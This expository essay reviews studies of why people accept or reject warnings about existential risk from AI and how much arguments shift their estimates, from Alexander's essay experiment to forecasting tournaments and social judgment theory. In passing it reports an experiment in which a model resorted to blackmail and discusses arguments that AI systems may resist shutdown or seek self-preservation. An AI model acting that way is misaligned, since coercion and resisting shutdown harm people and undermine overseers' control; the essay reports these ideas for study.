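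Field also gave participants articles on AI safety to read. Their concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the articles had any effect. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of disagreement, the change might have been clearer, though a short article can't replace years of study. Unfamiliarity could also result from motivated reasoning, because a researcher who doesn't want to worry can avoid reading about the subject. Or people may have learned the terms because they were already worried.

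### Fast growth and large numbers

Two other explanations have less to do with emotion, but campaigners often list them with the rest. The first is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose the amount of work an AI system can do doubles every six months. It grows from 1 unit to 4 in the first year. Someone who expects it to keep gaining 3 units a year predicts 16 after five years, but ten doublings give

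2¹⁰ = 1,024

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes forecasts of very rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. They cite experiments since the 1970s that found the bias even in highly educated people who knew about it. The bias can also affect how people respond to a threat. In 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans underestimated how fast COVID was spreading, and that correcting this mistake increased support for social distancing.

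The virus was spreading exponentially at the time, and anyone could check the case counts. People disagree about how to measure AI progress and how long it will continue at its present rate. All exponential growth eventually stops, so a sceptic who expects AI progress to slow down isn't making a mistake in arithmetic. The bias might explain why some people told Rethink Priorities that AI is "not a threat yet", but only those who accept that progress is exponential and then misjudge where it leads.

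The second explanation is *scope insensitivity*, or numbness to large numbers. PauseAI says people do not care ten times as much about 1,000 deaths as about 100. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Each group saw only one of these numbers, and people usually respond more to the size of a number when they can compare it with others.

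Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked participants to compare a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everyone. Participants generally ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but most saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and most people dying than between most people dying and everyone dying. When the researchers described a very good long-term future for the survivors, most participants judged the second difference to be greater. A person who cares mainly about people alive today can consistently think that the first several billion deaths are the worst part, so the initial answers may not reflect numbness. In any case, this is a reason to give extinction lower priority, not a reason to think it unlikely.

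### Explaining disbelief does not refute it

The experiments on fear appeals, death reminders, reactance and large numbers all used topics other than AI. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI and found that existential risk was the weakest theme (see the section on familiar harms). But they measured which messages people responded to, and a message can fail because it frightens people, seems implausible or bores them. Field's survey is about AI, but it supports an explanation based on what experts know.

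A more basic objection comes from C. S. Lewis, who made fun of people who explain why an opponent is wrong without first showing that he is wrong. An extreme example is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, by the pseudonymous A. Nobody, about why people reject an argument for human extinction. It calls replies such as "There are too many unknowns" psychological defence mechanisms, not logical objections. Yet having too many unknowns is a good reason to doubt a forecast, and a writer who treats every objection as a defence mechanism won't find out which ones are right.

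A simple calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that if the danger is real, 80% of people will reject the warning out of denial, and if it is imaginary, 80% will reject it because they see no good reason to believe it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.8, or 1, so widespread disbelief isn't evidence for or against the danger. A theory of denial can at most give a listener a reason to ignore how many people disbelieve, and it doesn't rebut any of their arguments.

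Sceptics such as LeCun and the Americans who rejected the CAIS statement have given arguments for their views. Some of the Americans' reasons may be rationalisations, but a person could hold any of them without being frightened.

Fear and identity can also explain belief in doom. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the reasoning of speakers on both sides of the debate. Six speakers said that complacency or denial delays work on AI safety. Two others said that fiction and culture have conditioned people to fear AI, and one attributed the fear to the status anxiety of men who feel threatened by something smarter than them. A sceptic could add that some believers enjoy feeling that they are saving the world.

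Fear can also make people believe in a threat that doesn't exist. Smart and Fejer (1974), a study in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, tested fear appeals about marijuana and about a drug the researchers had made up. The marijuana messages had little or no effect, but the message about the fictional drug had an effect size of 1.66, more than five times the average for fear appeals. Presumably the participants had no experience of the drug to compare the message with, and most newcomers are in the same position with advanced AI.

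Proponents can reply that they argue for the danger separately and use psychology only to understand why the argument fails to persuade. PauseAI mostly fits this description. It grants that people have good reason to be wary after so many failed doomsday predictions, and advises supporters to be patient with them. But it also says that the "correct explanation" for the warnings is that AI is dangerous and that other explanations appeal mainly because they are comforting, which assumes the point in dispute.

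Proponents also argue that the two sides' motives are unequal, because hardly anyone wants to believe that their children may die. That is a fair reason to expect more wishful thinking among sceptics than among believers. The argument is weaker for people who have already joined a community of believers, since they could lose friends and a job if they changed their minds.

PauseAI also gives the example of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and whose managers did not want to believe him. They may well have been in denial, but his warning deserved attention because he had a specific argument about the seals on the rocket boosters, whether or not they had a motive to ignore it.

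A researcher could test the theory of denial directly on AI risk by giving two randomly assigned groups the same warning and telling only one of them about a realistic way for ordinary people to reduce the danger. This extra information should, if anything, make the danger seem smaller. If the group that received it still gave a higher p(doom), feelings of helplessness were probably lowering the other group's estimates.

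## How far direct arguments about AI risk change minds

Researchers can test how persuasive the argument for existential risk is by giving it to people and seeing whether they change their minds. In 2016, years before ChatGPT, Scott Alexander ran the largest trial with full-length essays on his own readers.

### An experiment with four essays

In an experiment reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Scott Alexander assigned readers one of five essays by the last digit of their date of birth, which is close to random. Four essays argued that advanced AI could be dangerous: one from the popular blog Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's own, and two by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth was a placebo, an essay by Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure whose essay they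 had. One commenter counted 3,627 people in the first round. About 70% said they had finished their essay.

Participants rated their concern about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10, which Alexander had chosen beforehand as the main measure. Half answered both before and after reading, and the rest only afterwards, because he worried that people who remembered their first number would feel they ought to raise it. Answering beforehand made no visible difference. Concern rose by 0.5 points on average. Readers of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned afterwards than the placebo group. Concern did not differ significantly between the four essays, although Cantor says his was only about a fifth as long as the others.

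The half point is a change from before to after. Alexander shows the gap between the AI essays and the placebo only in a chart, so 0.5 is a rough guide to what the essays themselves achieved. He also asked about separate steps of the argument:

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
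| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

These are ratings from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so multiplying them would be meaningless. Readers found it fairly easy to believe that a hostile superintelligence would win, and harder to believe that anyone would build human-level AI this century. The essays barely changed their opinion about human-level AI. Readers today have used AI systems that didn't exist in 2016, and many of them probably need less persuading on that point.

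Some people believed every step of the argument but felt little concern. A commenter who went through the data found four people who gave the top score to human-level AI arriving, turning hostile and winning, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Others suggested that such people might expect someone clever to solve the problem in time, or might see no point in worrying about something nobody can stop.

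### How much of the half point was real

A month later Alexander questioned his readers again, and 2,347 of them answered. Average concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, so roughly two thirds of the rise remained, and all four groups were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. This is better evidence of a lasting change than any other study of general readers in this section provides. About 35% of the participants had dropped out, though. If every one of them had gone back to their old opinion, the rise that remained across the original group would be

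0.3 × 2,347/3,627 ≈ 0.2 points

That is a pessimistic assumption, and the truth is probably somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3.

Politeness is harder to rule out. A commenter pointed out that people could easily tell whether their essay was about AI risk, and that some might say they were a bit more worried because a writer they liked had tried to persuade them. He wondered whether the result would replicate if someone "less beloved" ran the study. Alexander answered that not everyone had guessed the design, since some people who got the placebo essay had written to say they couldn't see what it had to do with AI risk. He hoped to repeat the questions after a year, when people would have forgotten which essay they had read, but two readers told him they would remember.

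An essay about simulations also can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of reading about the subject. People who spend half an hour reading about AI may worry about it more even if the reasoning is poor. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) gives some reason to suspect this. The researchers showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or described its benefits. According to Neuroscience News, the three experiments had 10,800 participants in total, and the catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe. Headlines contain hardly any argument, so learning that somebody considered AI a catastrophic risk was enough to change people's answers.

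To measure the effect of the argument alone, a researcher would need a second group that reads either an equally alarming text with bad reasoning or an equally good essay on why AI is safe. If the reassuring essay lowered concern by half a point, the experiment would show that readers lean towards whatever they read last, as Alexander did when he read Velikovsky and his critics. Neither Alexander nor any of the later researchers included a reassuring essay.

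### Shorter readings and videos

In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis studied how news articles and videos affect people's views of AI risk for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks. She recruited 500 American and Dutch participants through Prolific for ten surveys of 50 people each. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after seeing one article or video. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

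She also asked participants to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. At the start, more than 90% didn't mention AI. Afterwards, between 26% and 64% either added AI or moved it up the list, depending on the article or video. This is almost no evidence of persuasion, because people who have just watched a video about AI causing extinction will naturally think of AI when asked what might cause it. The rise of 6.8 percentage points is more informative, but Georgiadis had no control group and didn't follow up with participants. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did, but the study used only ten articles and videos, so these videos may just have been good ones.

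Georgiadis had no control group, but opinions probably don't drift much by themselves during one session. In earlier experiments on conversations with AI systems, people in the control group talked about something unrelated and hardly changed their beliefs between the first questions and the last, according to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Participants may also have guessed what Georgiadis's questions were for, but a control group that watched an unrelated video wouldn't have ruled that out.

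A more recent study has a similar weakness. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a system "thinks", changes readers' opinions. It had little or no effect. To check that a text could change opinions at all, they gave 100 Americans with no background in computer science a "Doomsday" packet. It contained extracts from a survey of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper report on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its own model resorted to blackmail. They analysed the answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test.

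These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive. Their answers were about 147,000 times as likely if the packet changed opinions as if it didn't, a ratio called the *Bayes factor*. It measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. Readers also lost some confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37.

The result on loss of human control, the question closest to existential risk, was inconclusive, which is surprising because much of the packet was about that. One possible reason is that the researchers asked readers to rate different statements before and after, to avoid repetition. People can agree more with a second set of statements just because it is milder. The same problem affects the result on safety testing, where the questions also changed and everyone got them in the same order. The question about society stayed the same,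 so that result is the most trustworthy of the three. Hou and colleagues also had more than 700 participants who read neutral explainers about AI. These participants could have served as a control group for the Doomsday packet, but the main analysis only compared the packet readers' answers before and after reading it.

The most striking percentages come from the study with the weakest design. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, which argues for building a mass movement on AI safety, reports a pilot study of 100 people, 20 of them friends and family. Participants spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts, and 79% then said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. Wilson concludes that people's views on the risk are easy to influence. But participants judged their own change of mind right after reading, and three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more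 concerned" (the others were "less concerned" and "no change"), so someone answering at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time.

The Cohen's *f* of 0.228 that Wilson describes as a moderate effect on concern measures how much the four texts differed from each other, not how much they changed concern, and those differences weren't statistically significant. The story of a gradual loss of control scored highest and the explanation of how AI systems pursue goals scored lowest, but with about 25 readers per text, that could easily be chance.

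*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises a larger study, its author's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, which tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for how large people thought the risk was. Whether the message conveyed that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for support for regulation. This agrees with the research on fear appeals, in which messages worked better when they told people that acting helps. The finding on credibility is less useful to a speaker than it looks, because people who have just been persuaded by a message are also likely to call it credible.

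### Whether newcomers move more

An argument about AI risk should change a newcomer's mind more than that of someone who knows the subject. Someone who heard the argument years ago has already raised her estimate of the risk in response, so hearing it again gives her no new information.

The clearest evidence on how far direct arguments change minds comes from a Harvard event in March 2026, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming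 that companies go ahead largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

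(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The change shrinks steadily as familiarity grows, and Kestin and Soares calculate that a relationship this strong would rarely arise by chance. But the top row comes from only 15 people, nine of whom raised their estimates. To lift the group's average by 12 points, those nine must have gone up by about 20 points each, which in the middle of the scale is one step to the next range. The bottom row depends on two experts who lowered their estimates.

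The survey has other weaknesses, some of which the two men who ran it mention. They had no control group, and one of them gave the talk they were evaluating. They also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might decide that she had known only "a little" before, while someone who heard nothing surprising might rate herself an expert, and that alone would produce part of the pattern. The people who knew little also started with estimates about as high as everyone else's, so a sceptical newcomer who starts at 1% might respond quite differently.

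In 2016 Alexander found no clear difference. Hardly any of his readers, about 2%, had never heard of the debate, so he looked at the 38% who had only a little familiarity with it. Their concern rose by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for everyone, and he judged that the gap was too small to mean much in a smaller group. However, "everyone" includes those same people. If 38% of readers rose by 0.8 and the average was 0.5, the others rose by only about

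(0.5 − 0.38 × 0.8) / 0.62 ≈ 0.3

So the less informed readers may have changed their views more than twice as much as the rest. The figures are rounded and very uncertain, but they are consistent with the Harvard survey. Newcomers probably change their views more, but neither study is good enough for a reliable estimate of the difference.

### Specialists who read the arguments

AI researchers are the people whose opinion newcomers would most like to borrow, and some of them have been asked to consider the same arguments. Severin Field's survey, which he reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, included an experiment. He assigned each expert at random to one of four short texts:

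- the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why a system might pursue the wrong goals
- Bill Joy's well-known essay on the dangers of new technologies
- a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee
- an article from *Wired* about blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention existential risk and served as the baseline

The experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. None of the texts had a significant effect on their ratings, and those who read a warning responded much like those who read *Wired*.

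The baseline makes this design better than those of most studies of the public, since everyone read something about AI. Its weakness is the small sample, as only 87 of the 111 experts got past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the effects of two texts would have to differ by roughly 0.85 standard deviations for an ordinary test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average fear appeal has an effect about a third as large. So Field's experiment suggests that five minutes of reading won't transform an expert's opinion, but the experts could have changed their opinions as much as Alexander's readers did without his noticing.

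One expert wrote that the text offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that the author had simply extended a line through past data into the future, and added that he himself would be a very rich man if this worked. These objections are to particular arguments, and a different text might have answered them, so the failure of these three texts doesn't show that no argument would succeed.

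Vael Gates got results that look far better in interviews with 97 AI researchers in early 2022. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) reports that Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months later. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

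The follow-up question was yes-or-no and didn't ask what the effect was. A researcher could truthfully answer yes because she had become more worried, had found the arguments weaker than she expected, or now knew what "alignment" meant. There was no control group, and the interviewer also asked the follow-up question. The 51% who answered yes remembered the conversation and thought it had mattered, but that figure can't be compared with a rise in p(doom).

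During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked said they had changed their mind about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say yes, so the share among all interviewees is lower. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49). Little else predicted who would be affected. It made no difference whether people had found the arguments valid or how soon they expected human-level AI. There was weak evidence that people new to the subject were affected more, but Gates finds it hard to tell.

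### Long debate with money at stake

These studies used a short text or a single interview, which may be too little to persuade a specialist. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or other dangers, and about half were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

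According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts and superforecasters still disagreed on most of the risks at the end, although the organisers had expected them to learn from each other and arrive at similar numbers. The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%.

The institute followed this up in 2023 with 22 people from the two extremes, who tried together to find the root of their disagreement. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither had moved much. They disagreed far less about the next thousand years than about this century, so much of the dispute was about timing. The participants had joined because their opinions were extreme, so they are a poor guide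 to how an undecided expert would respond.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who follow the rules of probability and start from the same prior can't continue to disagree once each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on. The gap between the forecasters may have persisted because they started from different priors. Someone who starts from how rarely predicted catastrophes happen will have a very low initial estimate, much lower than someone who starts from what a superhuman system could do, and four months of discussion won't necessarily close that gap. The forecasters may also have doubted each other's judgement. Experts may think that superforecasters don't understand AI, while superforecasters may expect people who chose to study a danger to overrate it.

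The institute has since been able to check some of the shorter forecasts. By the middle of 2025, 38 questions had an answer, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and the superforecasters did about equally well overall. They were not equally good on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to the scores AI systems actually reached on three tests:

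| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. On MMLU alone, the outcome favours the experts' view of AI progress by 25 to 7.2, or about 3.5 to 1. Multiplying the three ratios would be wrong, because anyone surprised by one of these scores would probably be surprised by the others. The scores give the superforecasters a reason to raise their forecasts of AI's capabilities. It is less clear how much they should raise their estimate of extinction risk, since a sceptic can accept all these scores and still expect people to keep control.

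### Why specialists may move less

Part of the explanation is just that specialists already know more. Suppose a newcomer and a researcher both put the risk at 10%, and both hear an argument that would, by itself, suggest 50%. The newcomer's 10% is a guess, so she gives it no more weight than the argument and ends up halfway, at 30%. The researcher's 10% comes from years of experience, and she gives it nine times as much weight as the argument:

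(9 × 10% + 1 × 50%) / 10 = 14%

Both are behaving reasonably, but the researcher's experience may not deserve that much weight, because she may learn little about systems much more capable than people by building today's systems.

Field's explanation is that experts disagree about what kind of thing AI is. In his survey, people who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to think that future systems will have no goals or drives of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They were also more likely to want more powerful AI sooner. People who saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* tended to expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

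If he is right, that would explain why a short text fails. The argument that an AI might resist being switched off assumes that the AI has goals. An expert who thinks of AI as a tool doesn't share that assumption, so the argument seems absurd to her. Even if the text makes her doubt that AI will have no goals, she still believes that somebody can turn it off, and each belief supports the other. A speaker would have to address several beliefs together, starting with why a trained system might have anything like a goal.

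The evidence for two separate camps is weaker than Field suggests. He infers them from correlations, many of which are small. For example, experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). About a tenth of his sample were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and their answers differed greatly from everyone else's. They rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. A small group that is extreme on every question can create correlations in the whole sample even if the other experts' opinions don't cluster.

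The 21% given earlier as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence also needs correcting. It comes from Field's abstract, but his detailed results show that 21% knew the concept well or fairly well and another 63% had at most heard the name. Many experts still don't know the argument, and an expert who has never studied it is in some ways a newcomer, so ignorance can't be why experts as a group moved so little.

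Many researchers also reject an earlier step in the argument than the one about goals, because they don't believe human-level AI will arrive at all. In interviews from early 2022, Gates found that believing it will arrive was close to a precondition for worrying about it, and that those who didn't believe it were somewhat less likely to change their minds during the interview. Fewer researchers would say today that such systems will never exist, and since the OpenAI hacking incident of 2026 it has become harder to describe AI as a tool that does nothing unless somebody uses it. Nobody has repeated either study, so we don't know whether specialists have become easier to persuade.

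Motivated reasoning may also contribute, though it doesn't easily explain why months of discussion with experts failed to persuade the superforecasters, who had no careers in AI to protect and stood to win money by being accurate.

### The size of the effect

The three studies that measured people's concern or estimates before and after encountering the arguments suggest similar changes. Alexander's readers moved by half a point on a scale with nine steps, about 6% of its length. Georgiadis's participants moved by 6.8 percentage points and the Harvard audience by 6.4. The agreement is partly luck, since concern and probability are different measures. Still, the short video, the long essay and the hour's discussion all fell far short of a mass conversion.

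Real audiences seem to respond to these arguments about as cautiously as the invented listener in the earlier example, who multiplied her odds by 1.5 because she knew that false claims often convince her too. In Georgiadis's study, the average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, so the odds rose from 0.156 to 0.255, a factor of 1.6. At Harvard, the odds grew by a factor of 1.3. These calculations are crude because they treat the average as if it were one person.

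The real effect of the arguments is probably smaller than 6 points. Some of the rise is probably politeness, some comes from just thinking about the subject, and about a third faded within a month in the only study that checked. A lasting rise of 3 or 4 points is a reasonable guess for a general audience. Specialists may move less, but the studies of them are too small or too vague to estimate how much. People who hear the argument many times from different sources may move further, but no one has tested this.

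An average rise of a few points can hide large changes in a few people. At Harvard, 61% of the audience gave the same answer before and after, and most of the rise came from the third who raised theirs. That might be enough for a campaigner who wants volunteers, since she needs only the few who change a lot, but a rise of a few points won't make the public as a whole treat AI as an emergency. Someone who already gives extinction from AI a 15% chance without treating it as a priority would probably not behave differently at 19%.

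## Whether a weaker claim persuades more than a strong one

If the full argument for existential risk moves most listeners only a few points, a speaker may choose to make a weaker claim and hope that listeners who accept it will accept the rest later. Psychologists have studied since the 1950s how far a speaker's position should be from the audience's, and their results give this tactic some support, mainly when the speaker has little authority.

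### What a listener is prepared to consider

*Social judgment theory*, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland developed in the 1950s, treats an opinion as a range of positions instead of a single point. Sherif's *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* defines the *latitude of acceptance* as the position a person finds most acceptable, plus any others she can accept. The *latitude of rejection* is the position she finds most objectionable, plus any others she objects to. The *latitude of noncommitment* contains the positions she neither accepts nor rejects.

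To measure these ranges, Sherif gave 406 students nine statements about the 1956 American presidential election. They ranged from the claim that a Republican victory was absolutely essential for the country to the same claim about the Democrats. The students marked the statements they could accept and those they objected to, and could leave the rest blank. A similar list for AI might run from "AI is harmless" to "AI will almost certainly kill everyone", with "AI could cause serious accidents" somewhere in between.

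According to the theory, listeners move towards a message close to what they already accept and reject one far outside it. Sherif, Taub and Hovland's *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* gives the example of a man who thinks that peaceful atomic power is five years away. If he hears that experts expect it to take at least ten, he may raise his estimate to six or seven. In other cases, people reject the new figure and hold their old opinion more firmly.

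A claim can also be too weak to persuade, because a listener who already agrees with it has no reason to change her view. *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution* (2013) places the most effective message near the boundary between what the listener accepts and what she has no firm view on. A speaker who follows the theory should therefore make the strongest claim that the listener will still consider.

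How strong a claim people will consider depends on how committed they are to a position. Sherif describes a study in which about 300 students sorted 114 statements by how favourable each was to the social position of Black Americans. Students with strong opinions put a disproportionate number of statements at the extremes, especially the extreme opposite their own view. By analogy, an AI researcher who has argued for years that the danger is exaggerated may object to even a moderate warning. A newcomer has no position to defend, so she may be willing to consider a much stronger warning, though she may still find it implausible and trust the speaker less.

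### Distance and credibility

Early experiments gave conflicting results about how much people change their minds as a message gets further from their own opinion. *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (Nemecek, 1985) reviews them. Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found in 1957 that people changed their minds most when a message was moderately far from their own view. But when Philip Zimbardo led students to believe that a close friend disagreed with them, the students changed their opinions more the greater the disagreement was.

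Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, tried to reconcile the two results. Someone who hears a view that conflicts with her own can either change her mind or dismiss the speaker, and an authority is harder to dismiss than a stranger. In their experiment, students read an opinion about some lines of poetry. The opinion differed slightly, moderately or greatly from their own, and the researchers attributed it either to the poet T. S. Eliot or to an unknown student. When it was attributed to Eliot, readers changed their opinions more at a moderate difference than at a small one, and the change did not fall significantly at a large difference. When it was attributed to the student, they changed their opinions most at a moderate difference.

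Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko suspected that even an authority would fail to persuade people if he said something extreme enough. In 1966 they had people read recommendations to sleep anywhere from eight hours a night to none. When the source was highly credible, people generally changed their opinion more as the recommended hours fell, but the change dropped sharply at zero hours. Nemecek notes that this drop doesn't appear to have been statistically significant. People also knew from experience that they couldn't go without sleep, whereas nobody can refute a forecast of extinction that way.

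A simple formula gives this pattern. Suppose that a claim is *d* points away from a listener's opinion on a 100-point scale, and that she moves towards it by

movement = *d* · exp(−*d*/*k*)

A more distant claim requires a larger change in belief, which the first *d* represents, but it is also easier to dismiss, which the exponential term represents. Beliefs move most when *d* equals *k*, and *k* is larger for a more credible speaker.

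| Distance of the claim | Movement, less credible speaker (*k* = 30) | Movement, more credible speaker (*k* = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 30 | 11 | 18 |
| 60 | 8 | 22 |
| 80 | 6 | 21 |

The formula is only an illustration, and no one has fitted it to these experiments. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) notes that quantitative models of social judgment theory are scarce. Still, the formula shows why the same advice can't suit every speaker. With these numbers, an unknown campaigner does almost twice as well with a claim 30 points away as with one 80 points away, while a speaker with Geoffrey Hinton's reputation would do slightly worse with the milder claim.

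A claim weaker than what the listener already believes can also lower their belief. A listener at 40 who hears a speaker argue for 30 will move down by 7 or 8 points under the same formula. In the polls of September 2026, more than a third of American adults saw at least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity. A speaker who tells these people only that AI might cause accidents could leave them less worried.

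### Doubts about the turning point

In *On the Relevance of Social Psychology*, Sherif concedes that some studies find that persuasion increases steadily with the distance between a claim and the listener's own view, while others find that it peaks at moderate distances. He thinks the differences depend on who was speaking and how much the subject mattered to the listeners, but an explanation that involves so many factors is hard to test.

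The clearest evidence against a turning point comes from *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016). In the first experiment, 89 sociology students in the Netherlands gave opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, saw one other person's opinion and answered again. They moved more towards the other opinion when it was further from their own, by roughly a quarter to a third of a point for each extra point of distance. A second experiment with 100 students gave a broadly similar result, though the relationship was somewhat curved in one condition. The relationship stayed roughly linear even when the researchers gave participants reasons to dislike the other person.

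Some of this movement may be a statistical artefact. A student can be 80 points from someone else only if she starts within 20 points of one end of the scale, where a careless second answer is more likely to move her towards the middle, and so towards the other person. The researchers also chose questions with no correct answer and told students nothing about the other person's competence, so students had little reason to think that someone with a distant opinion was ignorant. Someone new to AI risk, by contrast, may think that a stranger who predicts extinction is ignorant.

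There is less reason to fear that a strong claim will backfire. Early writers expected messages in a listener's latitude of rejection (the range of positions they find unacceptable) to push them in the opposite direction, but *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reports that experiments didn't confirm this. People do seem to move away from a speaker who insults them, or when they have already announced their opinion in public. A speaker who calls a senator a fool on camera for doubting the risk of extinction would combine the two. In a private conversation, a claim that is too strong is more likely to have no effect than to make the listener less worried.

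Distance is also easy to confuse with surprise, because a message far from the listener's opinion is often unexpected. Surprise can make a speaker more persuasive. In a 1966 study by Elaine Walster and colleagues, people read an argument for giving law enforcement more power. The argument was at least as persuasive coming from a convicted mobster as from a prosecutor, presumably because the mobster had nothing to gain by it. Nemecek tried to separate distance from surprise in a study of 183 students at a small college, and found that distance still had an effect when surprise stayed the same. So a strong warning from the head of an AI company may be persuasive partly because it is unexpected, and a campaigner who repeats it word for word doesn't get that benefit.

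### What the weaker claim does for the stronger one

All these experiments measured how far people's opinions moved along a single scale. A speaker who thinks AI has an 80% chance of causing extinction, but says 20%, is still on the same scale as the listener. If she talks about serious accidents instead, she has partly changed the subject, and the listener may accept everything she says without changing his mind about extinction.

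Probability theory puts a limit on how much the weaker claim can help. Suppose that a listener gives extinction from AI a 1% chance, and gives a 50% chance to "a serious AI accident or something worse", which includes extinction. The speaker then convinces her that the second claim is certain. If she has learned nothing else, her probability of extinction becomes

0.01 / 0.5 = 2%

If she had already thought the weaker claim 90% likely, accepting it would raise her estimate of the probability of extinction only to 1.1%. A weaker claim that is easier to accept does less to raise a listener's estimate of the stronger one.

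By the same arithmetic, a weaker claim can help a lot if the listener doubts it and if the stronger claim depends on it. Suppose she thinks that AI could cause extinction only if AI systems came to resist human control, and gives that a 5% chance. If the speaker convinces her that they certainly will, extinction rises from 1% to 20%. So a speaker who wants to begin with something smaller would do better to pick a step in the argument than a milder disaster. (Replacing extinction with everyday harms is a different tactic again; see the section on familiar harms.)

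### What machine-learning researchers liked

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study on which introductions to AI safety appeal to machine-learning researchers. They chose researchers at random from those with papers at three leading conferences, and about 28 of them went through eight readings and recorded talks. The participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

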